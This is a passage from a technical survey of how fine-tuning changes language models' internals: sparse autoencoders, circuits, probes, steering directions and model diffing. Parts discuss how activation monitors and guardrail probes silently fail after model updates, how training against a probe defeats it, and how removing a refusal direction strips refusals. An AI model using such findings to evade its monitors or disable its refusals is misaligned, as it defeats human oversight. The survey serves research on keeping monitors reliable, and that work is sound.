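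5. If the refitted SAE still fits badly, train a new one on the tuned model with chat text in the mix, and give up on matching its latents one by one to the old ones.
6. Before using any particular latent, read the texts on which it is now most active in the tuned model and correct its label if necessary. Check that a classifier using only that latent still detects the property, and change its value to see whether the model's output responds.

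The last step applies even when every score is excellent. When studying a single behaviour, such as refusal, it also helps to measure how well the SAE reconstructs the relevant direction, because an SAE can lose a quarter of that direction and still recover 98% of the loss.

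## Checking whether a circuit survived fine-tuning

Fine-tuning usually doesn't change a model's architecture, so every attention head and MLP block in a base model's circuit still exists in the tuned model. But those components may now function differently, and others may have joined the circuit. A researcher can check in three steps: find the circuit in the base model, measure how much of the tuned model's task performance the same components account for, and copy activations from one model into the other to see which components improved. If the circuit's nodes are dictionary latents, as in attribution graphs, which trace how latents influence one another on a single prompt, the researcher first runs the tests in the previous section.

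### Measuring faithfulness

Faithfulness is the share of a model's performance that a circuit achieves by itself. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, write it as

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{F(C)}{F(M)},$$

where $F(M)$ is the full model's accuracy on the task and $F(C)$ is its accuracy when only the circuit $C$ works normally. To get $F(C)$, they replace the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over many prompts, which removes whatever that head would have contributed about the particular prompt. They leave all MLP blocks working. To test the base model's circuit in a tuned model, they keep the same list of heads and run it with the tuned model's weights.

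The ratio does not measure how well a model does the task. If the full model and the circuit are both right 20% of the time, faithfulness is 1. It can also exceed 1, because heads outside the circuit may make the right answer less likely.

Other papers define faithfulness differently. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses $1 - |F(M)-F(C)|/F(M)$, which lowers a circuit's score for doing better than the model. A circuit that outperforms its model by 12% scores 1.12 under the first formula and 0.88 under this one. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili, 2025) defines faithfulness as the gap $|F(M)-F(C)|$ itself, so lower is better.

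### A worked case: which box holds the apple?

Prakash and colleagues studied entity tracking, the ability to remember which object is in which container. Each prompt lists seven objects and their boxes, such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and ends with an incomplete sentence, such as "Box F contains the". The model should continue with "apple". Guessing randomly among the seven objects gives an accuracy of 0.14.

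They compared Llama-7B, a base model from Meta, with three models fine-tuned from it. Vicuna-7B was trained on users' conversations with a chatbot. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B were both trained on generated arithmetic problems, Goat-7B through LoRA and FLoat-7B through ordinary fine-tuning of all weights. Training on arithmetic made both models clearly better at tracking boxes, even though the problems had nothing to do with boxes.

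The researchers found the circuit in Llama-7B using path patching, which is activation patching restricted to one route between two parts of the model. For each of 300 prompts, they wrote a second version with different objects and labels and fed its activations along a single route. If $p$ is the normal probability of the right answer and $p'$ is the probability after patching, the route's score is $(p'-p)/p$, and the most negative scores mark the most important routes. They started with the attention heads that write directly to the output, then looked for the heads that feed those, and repeated this until they had four groups totaling 90 heads. They then dropped the heads that contributed less than 1%, which left 72.

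Information passes through the four groups in this order:

1. Structure Reader heads act where the box's label appears in the list, and collect information from the surrounding clause.
2. Position Detector heads act on the label in the question and work out where in the list the right object stands.
3. Position Transmitter heads carry that position to the last token.
4. Value Fetcher heads use the position to find the object and copy it to the output.

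The model looks up a position in the list and does not pass along the name of the box or the object until the end. The researchers tested this by patching in activations from other prompts. When the position heads' activations came from a prompt whose answer was third in the list, the model tended to name the third object in its own list. None of these tests established what the Structure Readers do, so their name is based only on where they attend.

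The researchers then ran the 72 heads in each tuned model, without adjusting the list.

| Model | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, 72 heads | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B (base) | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B (conversations) | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B (arithmetic, LoRA) | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B (arithmetic, all weights) | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random circuits of the same size scored about zero. Vicuna hardly improved at the task, so its faithfulness of 0.97 shows only that training on conversations did not damage the circuit. In Goat, the 72 heads outperform the whole base model, which is good evidence that the old circuit improved. But they account for only 7 of the 16 points Goat gained, and the other 9 depend on heads outside the circuit. Faithfulness can therefore be close to 0.9 even when most of the improvement comes from outside the circuit.

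When Prakash and colleagues searched for the circuit again in Goat and FLoat, they found 175 heads, including nearly all of the original 72. The added heads had the same roles as the old ones. Their conclusion that fine-tuning enhances an existing mechanism is therefore about how the models do the task, and it allows for many more heads taking part.

### Patching from one model into the other

Ordinary activation patching uses one model and two prompts. Cross-model activation patching, which Prakash and colleagues introduced, uses two models and one prompt:

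1. Run the tuned model on a prompt and store the outputs of one group of heads, at the tokens where that group acts.
2. Run the base model on the same prompt, but replace the outputs of the same heads with the stored ones.
3. Let the base model's remaining layers finish the computation, and record its answer.
4. Repeat this for many prompts and for each group, and compare the accuracy with what each model scores by itself.

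Patching only the Value Fetchers raised Llama-7B to the full accuracy of Goat or FLoat. Patching the Position Transmitters also helped a lot, though less. These results show that the base model's later layers could use the tuned model's activations. If fine-tuning had rotated the directions involved, the patch could have failed even if the circuit had improved a lot, so a failed patch is hard to interpret.

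The success of the Value Fetcher patch can't be credited to those heads alone, because they come last in the circuit and their outputs in the tuned model already benefit from any improvement in the earlier groups. The patch also included newly recruited heads, since the researchers took the heads from the larger circuits of Goat and FLoat. The Position Transmitter result locates the improvement more precisely, because the base model's own Value Fetchers still had to do the final step. It shows that the tuned models send better information about position, but not how much the Value Fetchers themselves improved.

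### When the connections change

Llama-7B could already track entities fairly well. Wang and colleagues instead chose tasks that base models mostly fail: addition and subtraction, multiplication and division, number sequences, least common multiples, and linear functions. They fine-tuned three older open models with 1.4 to 6.7 billion parameters and looked for circuits at successive checkpoints.

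They used edge attribution patching, which estimates how much the output would change if one connection, or edge, carried its value from a corrupted prompt, such as one with a minus sign in place of a plus. The method uses gradients to estimate this for all edges at once, whereas path patching tests them one by one. They kept the top 5% of edges. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, these circuits were more than 80% faithful on nearly every task, both before and during fine-tuning. The lowest figure was 77.5%, for addition and subtraction before fine-tuning.

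Wang and colleagues measure faithfulness by comparing output probabilities, so a circuit can be faithful on a task the model cannot do if it reproduces the model's wrong answers. As a further check, they altered between 10% and 90% of the problems and searched for circuits again. The pre-trained model's circuits changed less than those of a model with random weights, so the method was finding some real structure.

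Most nodes stayed in the circuit during fine-tuning, but edges changed two to three times as fast as nodes, relative to their initial numbers. These changes were concentrated in the middle layers and became rarer as accuracy levelled off. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning forms a new circuit, mainly by reconnecting parts that were already in use.

Part of this difference comes from how they count changes. A node stays in the circuit as long as any of its edges does, so a head could lose nine of its ten connections and still count as unchanged. An edge whose score is near the cut-off can also drop out at one checkpoint and return at the next, which adds two changes to the total. The result would be stronger if Wang and colleagues had shown that the new connections carry different information, as Prakash and colleagues did for the roles of heads.

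### Strengthened, corrupted and repaired

Chhabra and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, which has only 144 attention heads, on a task for which researchers had already mapped the circuit in detail. In "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to", the next word should be "Rebecca", the name that occurs only once. Some heads detect the repeated name, S-Inhibition heads steer attention away from it, and Name Mover heads copy the other name to the output. Negative Name Movers make the right name less likely, and backup heads take over if the Name Movers fail.

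The score is the difference between the logits (the model's raw scores for each possible next token) of the right name and the repeated name. Fine-tuning on the task raised it from 3.55 in the original model to 11.56 after three epochs (passes through the data) and 26.83 after a hundred. Heads outside the original circuit contributed about 2.2 of the score at three epochs and only 0.4 at a hundred, so the original heads produced most of the score throughout and nearly all of it by the end. One backup head turned into a regular Name Mover. The Negative Name Movers, which work against the right answer, also became stronger.

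Chhabra and colleagues also patched attention patterns from the tuned model into the original one. This copies only where each head attends, while the original model still supplies the content the head moves. Performance rose for the heads in the original circuit, which shows that better attention accounts for part of the gain.

They then trained the original model on corrupted sentences that ended with the repeated name, as in "Mark gave flowers to Mark". After five epochs the score had fallen to −11.06. Most of the change was in the known circuit, where the Name Movers now promoted the repeated name and the Negative Name Movers suppressed it. Listing the important heads before and after this training would have given much the same list, although several heads had reversed their function.

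Retraining on correct sentences restored the mechanism within a few epochs and made it stronger than it was originally. Chhabra and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on clean data could therefore defend against poisoned training data. They found the same pattern of strengthening, corruption and repair in a second GPT-2 circuit, which compares numbers.

### Do these findings conflict?

Prakash and colleagues compared heads and their functions, while Wang and colleagues compared heads and connections, so their results mostly describe different things. A model can keep its heads, reconnect some of them and still solve the task in the same way. The studies also differed in whether the model could already do the task before fine-tuning, and a model that can has more to build on.

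Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (*Rewired or Gated?*, 2026) measured heads, connections and behaviour in base and instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, each with 3 to 4 billion parameters. They gave the models false statements, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball, and had them complete a sentence about the same fact. The base models followed the falsehood in 65% to 87% of cases and the tuned models in 22% to 37%. The heads behind this choice were largely the same in the base and tuned models. Their overlap, the number of heads important in both models divided by the number important in either, averaged 0.60 to 0.82, compared with 0.39 to 0.61 for connections. Disabling the five heads that most strongly promoted the false answer reduced how often the base models gave it by 31 to 83 percentage points, while disabling random heads in the same layers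 did almost nothing.

Stable heads with less stable connections are what we would expect if both earlier studies were right. But the overlap of connections depends heavily on how many the researcher counts. For Qwen it was 0.67 among the top 10 connections, 0.39 among the top 50 and 0.35 among the top 1,000. Pandere and colleagues chose the top 50 as their cut-off in advance, which protects against picking a convenient number afterwards, but a finding that connections changed still can't be compared across papers unless the cut-off is given. They also infer that probes and steering methods built on base models should work on the tuned versions. Their evidence supports this for interventions on whole heads, but it doesn't show that the directions a probe reads are unchanged.

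In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) disagree with the view that a circuit's components stay stable. They followed circuits through supervised fine-tuning in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, and found that attention components changed a great deal, even on tasks the models had already mastered. MLP components changed much less. Their main measure adds up the absolute change in every edge's effect, so it would also rise if each edge became stronger and none was replaced, as happened with many of the heads in GPT-2. Stronger edges can't fully explain the result, though, because they also report that many critical components were replaced.

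The disagreement matters to anyone who wants to use a circuit to decide which weights to train. Chen and colleagues froze everything outside the base model's circuit and found that this worked no better on an arithmetic task than training an equally large random selection of components. Using the circuit of a model that had already been fine-tuned worked better. Wang and colleagues gave larger LoRA adapters to the layers whose edges had changed most, which improved on standard LoRA by 2.46% on average. Both improvements relied on information available only after fine-tuning, which limits its value for planning the first run.

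### Abilities that remain but go unused

If a tuned model stops doing something, the circuit responsible may be gone, or the model may just no longer use it. Two early studies pointed to the second possibility. Jain and colleagues (2023) ran controlled experiments on transformers built to carry out known procedures, so they knew the mechanism before fine-tuning. Prakash and colleagues summarise the result by saying that fine-tuning rarely altered the abilities the models already had. Lee and colleagues (2024) studied models that DPO had made less toxic. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (Gupta and Gupta, 2026) summarises their finding by saying that DPO bypassed the existing abilities without removing them, and that they remained recoverable.

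Faithfulness alone can't detect a bypass, because the old circuit would score badly in the tuned model even if every part of it still worked, since it no longer receives the right input. Cross-model patching in the opposite direction, from the base model to the tuned model, can help. If supplying the base model's activations at the start of the circuit restores the behaviour, the later parts are intact.

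More recent studies have found the reverse, where fine-tuning brings an unused mechanism into use. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, examined why models abandon a correct answer when the user hints at a wrong one. Most base models already did this in plain text. They rarely did it in chat format, but mainly because they seldom got the answer right in that format. Fine-tuning the Llama-3.1-8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without such hints made it give way in chat format as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples. The same few heads were largely responsible. A researcher who compared the base and fine-tuned models only in chat format would have concluded that post-training created the behaviour.

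The repaired GPT-2 circuit is weaker evidence of a hidden ability than it seems. The corrupted model relearned the task quickly, but the original model also improved quickly when trained on the same sentences. Fast relearning might mean that the old mechanism survived the corruption, or only that the task is easy for this model to learn.

### Chat models and reinforcement learning

Gupta and colleagues also copied the base model's query and output weights for the heads involved into tuned models. These weights determine what a head attends to and what it outputs. The tuned models still followed hints about as often, so the change in behaviour did not come from those weights. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) likewise reports that the heads behind agreement with a user exist in the base model. But the ten strongest heads that carry the user's opinion had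 an effect of 0.116 after instruction tuning, compared with 0.051 before, while the heads that retrieve the answer hardly changed.

The final stage of reinforcement learning made models more susceptible to hints in 12 of 13 tests. To locate the cause, Gupta and colleagues ran the checkpoint from before this stage with the later checkpoint's attention patterns in six middle layers, and vice versa. In two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the swap moved each checkpoint 61% to 73% of the way to the other's susceptibility. In one of the models, some random sets of layers did as well, but these included the layer with the most important head for writing the answer. Random sets without that layer moved the checkpoints less than 30% of the way. The six layers lie just below the first of the heads known to attend to the hint. Swapping attention patterns at those heads alone had little or no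 effect in one model and closed less than half the gap in the other. The circuit diagram could therefore be correct for both checkpoints even though much of the change happened outside it.

Gupta and Gupta trained several copies of one instruction-tuned model with GRPO, supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and tested whether the copies' answers followed a text that contradicted what the model had memorised. In every copy they examined, seven or eight of the eight most important heads were the same as before training. This overlap is not very surprising for GRPO, which barely changed the behaviour, but it is more informative for DPO, which raised the share of answers that followed the text from 59% to 96% on one dataset. They also ran the same search on a fact-recall task and found none of the eight heads. This control is worth copying because unrelated tasks can rely on many of the same heads.

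The overlap expected by chance also depends on the size of the circuits. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model kept about 52% of its original circuit's heads after supervised fine-tuning on science questions, and about 68% after further training with reinforcement learning. But the circuits contain about half of all the heads in the model. A random selection of heads as large as the fine-tuned model's circuit would include 46% of the original circuit's heads, so 52% is hardly more than chance. The 68% is clearly above the 51% expected by chance for the model trained with reinforcement learning.

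In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025) scored the edges of four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They report stronger and more varied edge activity after PPO and GRPO, and weak or inconsistent changes after DPO. For one GRPO model, average edge strength rose by 4% to 19% on one set of problems but fell slightly in three of four settings on another. The only DPO model came from a different family than the PPO model and one of the GRPO models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method.

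### How much circuits vary without any fine-tuning

Nearly all these experiments used models with at most 9 billion parameters and tasks with a one-word or multiple-choice answer. Many left the MLP blocks out of the search. Pandere and colleagues gave their instruction-tuned models text without the usual chat markers, which kept the inputs identical but tested the models outside their normal format. It is unclear how well these results carry over to a much larger model writing a long answer.

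Circuit-finding methods also give varying results on a single model. Chen and colleagues repeatedly searched for a circuit using different random fifths of the same dataset. In two of their fine-tuned models, the rankings of attention edges from different samples correlated at only 0.75 to 0.78. Pandere and colleagues found correlations of 0.69 to 0.72 between the edge rankings of base and tuned models. The methods and tasks differ, so we can't subtract one figure from the other, but sampling noise could account for a large part of an apparent change in connections.

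*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) points out that this literature usually compares one base model with one tuned model, and proposes counting a difference only if it exceeds the variation between repeated training runs. For circuits, that means searching the base model at least twice with different prompts and, where possible, repeating the fine-tuning with another random seed. If the base and tuned models' circuits differ no more than the circuits found in two searches of the base model, there is no evidence yet that fine-tuning changed the circuit.

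## Carrying probes and steering directions over to the tuned model

Even if a tuned model uses the same attention heads as its base model, the directions that probes and steering vectors depend on may have changed. Rebuilding either takes labelled examples. Someone who monitors the tuned model with an old probe may not notice that the probe has stopped working.

### Three tests, and why they can disagree

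The truthfulness probe described earlier is a difference of means, and researchers find directions for other properties in the same way. If $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average activations, at one layer and token position, over texts that have a property and texts that lack it, the direction is

$$d = \mu_+ - \mu_-.$$

Doing this in both models gives $d_{\text{base}}$ and $d_{\text{tuned}}$. The quickest of three tests is to compute their cosine similarity. The second test uses $d_{\text{base}}$ as a probe on the tuned model's activations and compares its accuracy with that of a probe built on the tuned model. The third adds $d_{\text{base}}$ to the tuned model's activations and compares the effect on the output with that of adding $d_{\text{tuned}}$. The last two tests need the tuned model's own direction as a baseline because some properties are hard to read or steer in any model.

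Suppose that true statements have an average activation of (2, 0) in the base model and false ones (−2, 0), so the direction from false to true is (4, 0). After tuning, the averages are (2, 3) and (−2, −3), and the direction is (4, 6). The cosine between the two directions is only 0.55. But the old probe uses only the first number, which still separates true from false as well as it did before tuning, so its accuracy doesn't change. If the tuned model's answer now depends only on the second number, steering with the old direction has no effect on it. Adding (4, 0) to a false statement's activation gives (2, −3), which the probe classifies as true while the model still answers "false". Adding (4, 6) gives (2, 3) and changes the answer.

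A high cosine can be just as misleading. Suppose a third number, which has no influence on the verdict, differs by 20 between the two groups in both models. The directions become (4, 0, 20) and (4, 6, 20), and their cosine is 0.96, but the old direction still can't steer the model. Real activations contain a few very large numbers. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports raw cosines from 0.63 to 0.99 for one pair of models, depending on which prompts were averaged. Dividing each number by its standard deviation in the base model keeps the large ones from dominating the cosine.

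Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two models derived from each, a chat model and a reasoning model that was fine-tuned on text written by DeepSeek-R1. The direction from harmless to harmful prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC (the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one) changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. Directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", rotated by similar amounts in the reasoning models.

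Geometry explains part of this. If the two groups form round clouds of equal size, a probe that is off by an angle $\theta$ keeps a share $\cos\theta$ of the distance between them, and

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(d'/\sqrt{2}\right),$$

where $d'$ is that distance in standard deviations and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.90 means a $d'$ of 1.81. A rotation of 32 degrees reduces it to 1.54, which still gives an AUC of 0.86. The probes did even better than this formula predicts on the reasoning models, keeping 88% to 98% of the separation instead of 82% to 86%. Part of the rotation was probably perpendicular to the probe's weights, as in the example above.

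### Facts, truthfulness, confidence and refusal

Du and colleagues compared base and tuned models on four subjects. They mainly used Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, each in a base version, an instruction-tuned version and a version with only supervised fine-tuning.

To find where the models store facts, they patched activations between true and false statements about cities, the sizes of numbers, Spanish vocabulary and facts from the fine-tuning data. The maps of important layers and tokens correlated at 0.98 or higher between the base and instruction-tuned versions. However, they set all values in the lower half of the range to zero before comparing the maps, which hides small changes. Single locations still differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they patched from one model into the other, the base model's activations nearly always worked in the tuned model, but the tuned model's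 activations often failed in the base model. They conclude that the old representations of facts still work and that post-training adds new ones.

For truthfulness, they built each probe on five of the six sets of statements and tested it on the remaining one. On the instruction-tuned Llama, the base model's probe was 81% to 99% accurate. It was at most 2.3 percentage points worse than the tuned model's own probe, and on three of the six sets it was better. When used for steering, the base model's direction moved the tuned model 66% to 90% of the way from its original verdict to full confidence in the opposite one, compared with 62% to 88% for the tuned model's own direction. The Mistral models showed the same pattern.

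Tuned models are often more confident than base models, so Du and colleagues looked at entropy neurons. These are units in the last MLP block that change how spread out the output probabilities are without changing which token ranks first. They picked ten in each model and found that eight to ten were the same in every pair of base and tuned models, including the Llama-2-7B pair. They conclude that these neurons do not explain the difference in confidence. However, they chose and compared the neurons by their weights alone, so the neurons could still be more or less active after post-training.

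Refusal was the exception. They tested Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-1.5-0.5B as well as the Llama models, and computed refusal directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. They then removed the direction while the model read harmful prompts, or added it for harmless ones, and counted the responses that opened with a refusal.

| Tuned model | Test | No change | Own direction | Base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
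| Llama, supervised only | Removed, harmful prompts | 99% | 79% | 99% |
| | Added, harmless prompts | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Llama, instruction-tuned | Removed, harmful prompts | 98% | 1% | 95% |
| | Added, harmless prompts | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma, instruction-tuned | Removed, harmful prompts | 98% | 0% | 87% |
| | Added, harmless prompts | 2% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen, chat | Removed, harmful prompts | 85% | 4% | 13% |
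| | Added, harmless prompts | 3% | 68% | 27% |

Du and colleagues conclude that refusal directions transfer poorly from base to tuned models. That conclusion fits Llama and Gemma better than Qwen, where removing the base direction eliminated most refusals. The setup may make transfer look somewhat worse than it is. In Llama, the base direction comes from the fourth-to-last token of the prompt and the instruction-tuned direction from the last. The researchers also kept each direction's original length when adding it, so a shorter base direction would have had less effect. Neither point explains why removing the base direction failed in Gemma, because both Gemma directions came from the same layer and token, and a direction's length doesn't affect removal.

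### Why truthfulness carries over better

Whether a statement is true helps predict the text that follows it, so a base model is likely to represent truth before any tuning. It is less likely to represent a decision to decline a request. The base Llama refused only 21% of the harmful prompts, so the difference between its activations on harmful and harmless prompts probably reflects mostly the subject of the request. In the tuned model, that difference also reflects the decision to refuse.

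Yeo and colleagues provide some support for this explanation. They found separate features for harm and for refusal in tuned Gemma and Llama models, and weakening the harm features also weakened the refusal features. A probe for harmful requests needs only the harm features, which may be why Tsatsos's probes transferred so well when refusal directions did not.

Even a truth probe that transfers perfectly does not guarantee that the base and tuned models use the truth in the same way, because a model can represent the truth and still answer wrongly. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested statements with and without negation. Probes could detect their truth almost perfectly in every model, but several base models did not use this information in their answers. Post-training corrected the answers, and from the middle layers onward the correction was in the activations at the tokens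 after the statement. On another task, distinguishing human-written from AI-written German texts, post-training made the answers worse on average, although probes separated the texts well.

### Is the refusal direction new?

*Base LLMs refuse too*, a 2024 study, found that base models refused 48% of harmful requests and chat models refused 90%, while both refused 3% of harmless ones. It concluded that chat training strengthened an existing mechanism in Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B. The researchers could cause or prevent refusals in a base model with a direction taken from the chat model.

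This is compatible with the table above. If a base model has the later steps of refusal but rarely uses them, a direction from the chat model can trigger them, while a direction estimated from the base model's own activations will work poorly. Other behaviours show the same asymmetry. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) reports that instruction vectors taken from tuned models worked nearly as well in three of the base models, while the base models' own vectors were weaker.

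Recent base models may have learned to refuse from chatbot conversations in their pre-training data. LLaMA 1 7B, whose data predates ChatGPT, did not fit the pattern of Qwen and Gemma. In a comment on *Base LLMs refuse too*, one of the researchers added that Pythia 12B, also trained on older data, refused 13% of harmful requests. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) found that the base model's direction had almost no effect on refusal in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, and that a direction that did affect refusal appeared with supervised fine-tuning.

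Galichin and colleagues argue for reuse on different grounds. They tried to rebuild the refusal direction of the Gemma 2 2B chat model from latents of an SAE trained on the base model. They chose the 64 latents whose activity in the chat model rose most on harmful prompts, then fitted the weighted sum of their directions that came closest to the refusal direction. The sum had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction, so it explains about 26% (0.51²) of that direction's squared length.

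Even so, the rebuilt direction had much of the original's effect. Removing it lowered the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 100% to about 10%, the same as removing the original direction. Adding it made the model refuse about half of harmless prompts. A direction rebuilt from latents chosen by their activity in the base model reached a cosine of only 0.34 and had much less effect. About 70% of responses were still safe after it was removed, and the model refused under 5% of harmless prompts when it was added. Only five of the 64 latents were in both sets.

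The overlap with the base dictionary is larger than chance would explain. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 numbers, so 64 random directions would capture less than 3% of the target's squared length on average. The interventions also show that directions already in the base model's dictionary are enough to control refusal in the chat model, but they don't show that post-training added nothing. The missing 74% could contain a new direction. Similar effects are also weak evidence of a shared direction, since *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that distinct directions can produce the same refusal rate with different styles of refusal.

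The results also don't show that the 64 latents meant the same thing before tuning. The two sets overlap only slightly, perhaps because tuning brought different latents into use. Part of the difference may also come from the prompt format, since Galichin and colleagues read the chat model at the last token of its chat template and the base model at a line break after the instruction.

The answer may also depend on how a developer trains refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) applied several post-training methods to three base models, using closely matched data. According to Tsatsos's summary, it found that some methods produce a distinct refusal mechanism.

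### How long a frozen probe lasts

Further fine-tuning can degrade probes trained on a tuned model. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two instruction-tuned models, froze them and tested them after twelve kinds of update. Quantization, which stores the weights with less precision, reduced AUC by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of cases. LoRA fine-tuning did so in 43%, and LoRA on a quantized model in 54%. Duan counts a probe with an AUC below 0.70 as unusable, and about 14% of the probes fell below that threshold after fine-tuning.

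The damage depended heavily on the property being probed. Across all updates, probes for personal information lost at least 0.05 in 57% of cases, probes for harmfulness did so in 36%, and probes that distinguish unsafe requests from similar safe ones did so in 8%. Probes retrained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so the updated models still contained most of the information.

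These losses are much larger than the ones Tsatsos found after full post-training. Part of the gap may arise because Duan's probes use only the last token of a prompt, while Tsatsos's average activations over the last eight. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also found losses of 8 to 10 AUC points in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model after it was trained to refuse. Describing each activation by its similarity to a common set of reference examples reduced the losses.

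A monitor can stop working even when its AUC is stable, because AUC does not depend on the threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts and then updated the model. In eight of nine tests, nearly all of them from base to instruction-tuned models, the share of benign prompts flagged at least doubled. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUC fell by less than 0.006. If benign scores follow a normal distribution, a 1% threshold lies 2.33 standard deviations above their average. Raising every score by one standard deviation would put 9% of benign prompts above the threshold and leave AUC unchanged.

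In a second set of nine tests, mostly of updates to models that were already instruction-tuned, the rate at least doubled in two and fell sharply in one. In that last test, of an update to Mistral's instruction-tuned model, the probe's detection of harmful prompts dropped from 74% to 37%.

The first round of fine-tuning seems to cause the largest change. Shire and Kim found that supervised fine-tuning of OLMo 2 multiplied the false-alarm rate by 5.9, though the prompt format changed at the same step. Each later stage raised the rate by only 5% or 6%. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tracked a probe that detects whether a model is being tested. In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the probe's direction in the base model had a cosine similarity of 0.72 with its directions after later training stages, which had similarities of at least 0.998 with each other.

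Results for reinforcement learning are mixed. Tsatsos found that the available checkpoints had hardly moved from their base models. But in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714 during training on a coding reward, and refitting the probe raised it only to 0.792. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) studied the special case of training a model against a probe. Refitted probes rotated by up to about 90 degrees, and the frozen probe stopped tracking the behaviour.

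These results don't support a fixed schedule for refitting. Duan recommends checking probes after every fine-tuning update, and that check should include the false-alarm rate. The interval may need to be short during continued training, because *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports probes that decayed almost to chance within 1,500 steps.

### Repairs

If the probe's AUC has held up, resetting the threshold may be enough. Shire and Kim ran stored benign prompts through the updated model and set the threshold at the score that 1% of them exceeded. This returned the false-alarm rate to its target in all nine of their first tests and required no new labels.

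If AUC has fallen, a linear map between the two activation spaces can help. The researcher runs the same unlabelled texts through both models and finds the matrix $A$ and offset $p$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \left\|A x_i^{\text{tuned}} + p - x_i^{\text{base}}\right\|^2.$$

The old probe then takes $Ax+p$ as input instead of $x$. Duan used a map of this kind to repair all 111 probes that needed it. The criterion for success was lenient: a repair had to recover half the lost AUC or bring it above 0.70. But probes for personal information returned to 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Maps fitted on mismatched pairs of texts made the probes much worse, so an arbitrary map would not have produced these gains. In Shire and Kim's tests, one type of map kept AUC high, but the false-alarm rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 every time, so the threshold needs resetting after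 the map is applied.

To carry over a steering direction, the map has to run from the base model to the tuned one, and the direction becomes $A d_{\text{base}}$. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025), which moves steering vectors from small models to larger ones, also adds the offset $p$ to the vector. This is unnecessary for a difference of means, because the offset appears in both means and cancels.

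Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, found that probes and steering vectors carried between models of different sizes in this way performed nearly as well as ones built directly on the target model. Results were weaker for vectors that steer models to follow instructions. The researchers suspect this is because they computed those vectors at chat-template tokens, which were absent from the map's training text. A map for a chat model should therefore be fitted on conversations in that model's own template.

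Re-estimating the direction on the tuned model is the most reliable repair, though it requires labels. The prompts should use the tuned model's chat template, and the researcher should choose the layer and token position again, then test the result on held-out prompts. The new probe may be better than the original. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) found that truth probes made fewer errors on OLMo 3's post-trained versions than on its base model, regardless of the number of labels. For refusal in models like Llama and Gemma, re-estimation is probably the only one of these repairs that will work, because a map can only carry over what the base direction already captured.

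## Finding the features that fine-tuning added or changed

The tests for circuits, probes and steering directions start from a behaviour or property the researcher has chosen, so they can't find changes that nobody thought to look for. Model diffing is meant to find such changes by comparing the internals of two models and listing the differences. An obvious first attempt is to train one SAE on the base model and another on the tuned model, then look for latents in the second that have no counterpart in the first.

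### Why two separate SAEs are not enough

Two SAEs trained with different random seeds share only some of their latents, even on the same model and data. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on one MLP block of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of them. At that rate, comparing two identical models using separately trained SAEs would turn up more than 90,000 "new" latents. The problem appeared in several layers of three models and was worse for TopK SAEs than for ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, which grows with the total size of the latents' values.

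The mismatched latents may matter less than one would expect from their number. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the latents that recur across seeds carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The others mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text and have little effect individually. Together, though, they cover small subspaces that recur across seeds, which each run divides into different latents. A researcher could compare only the recurring latents, but identifying them requires several SAEs per model, and a feature added by a small amount of fine-tuning might well be among the rare ones left out.

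### One dictionary for two models

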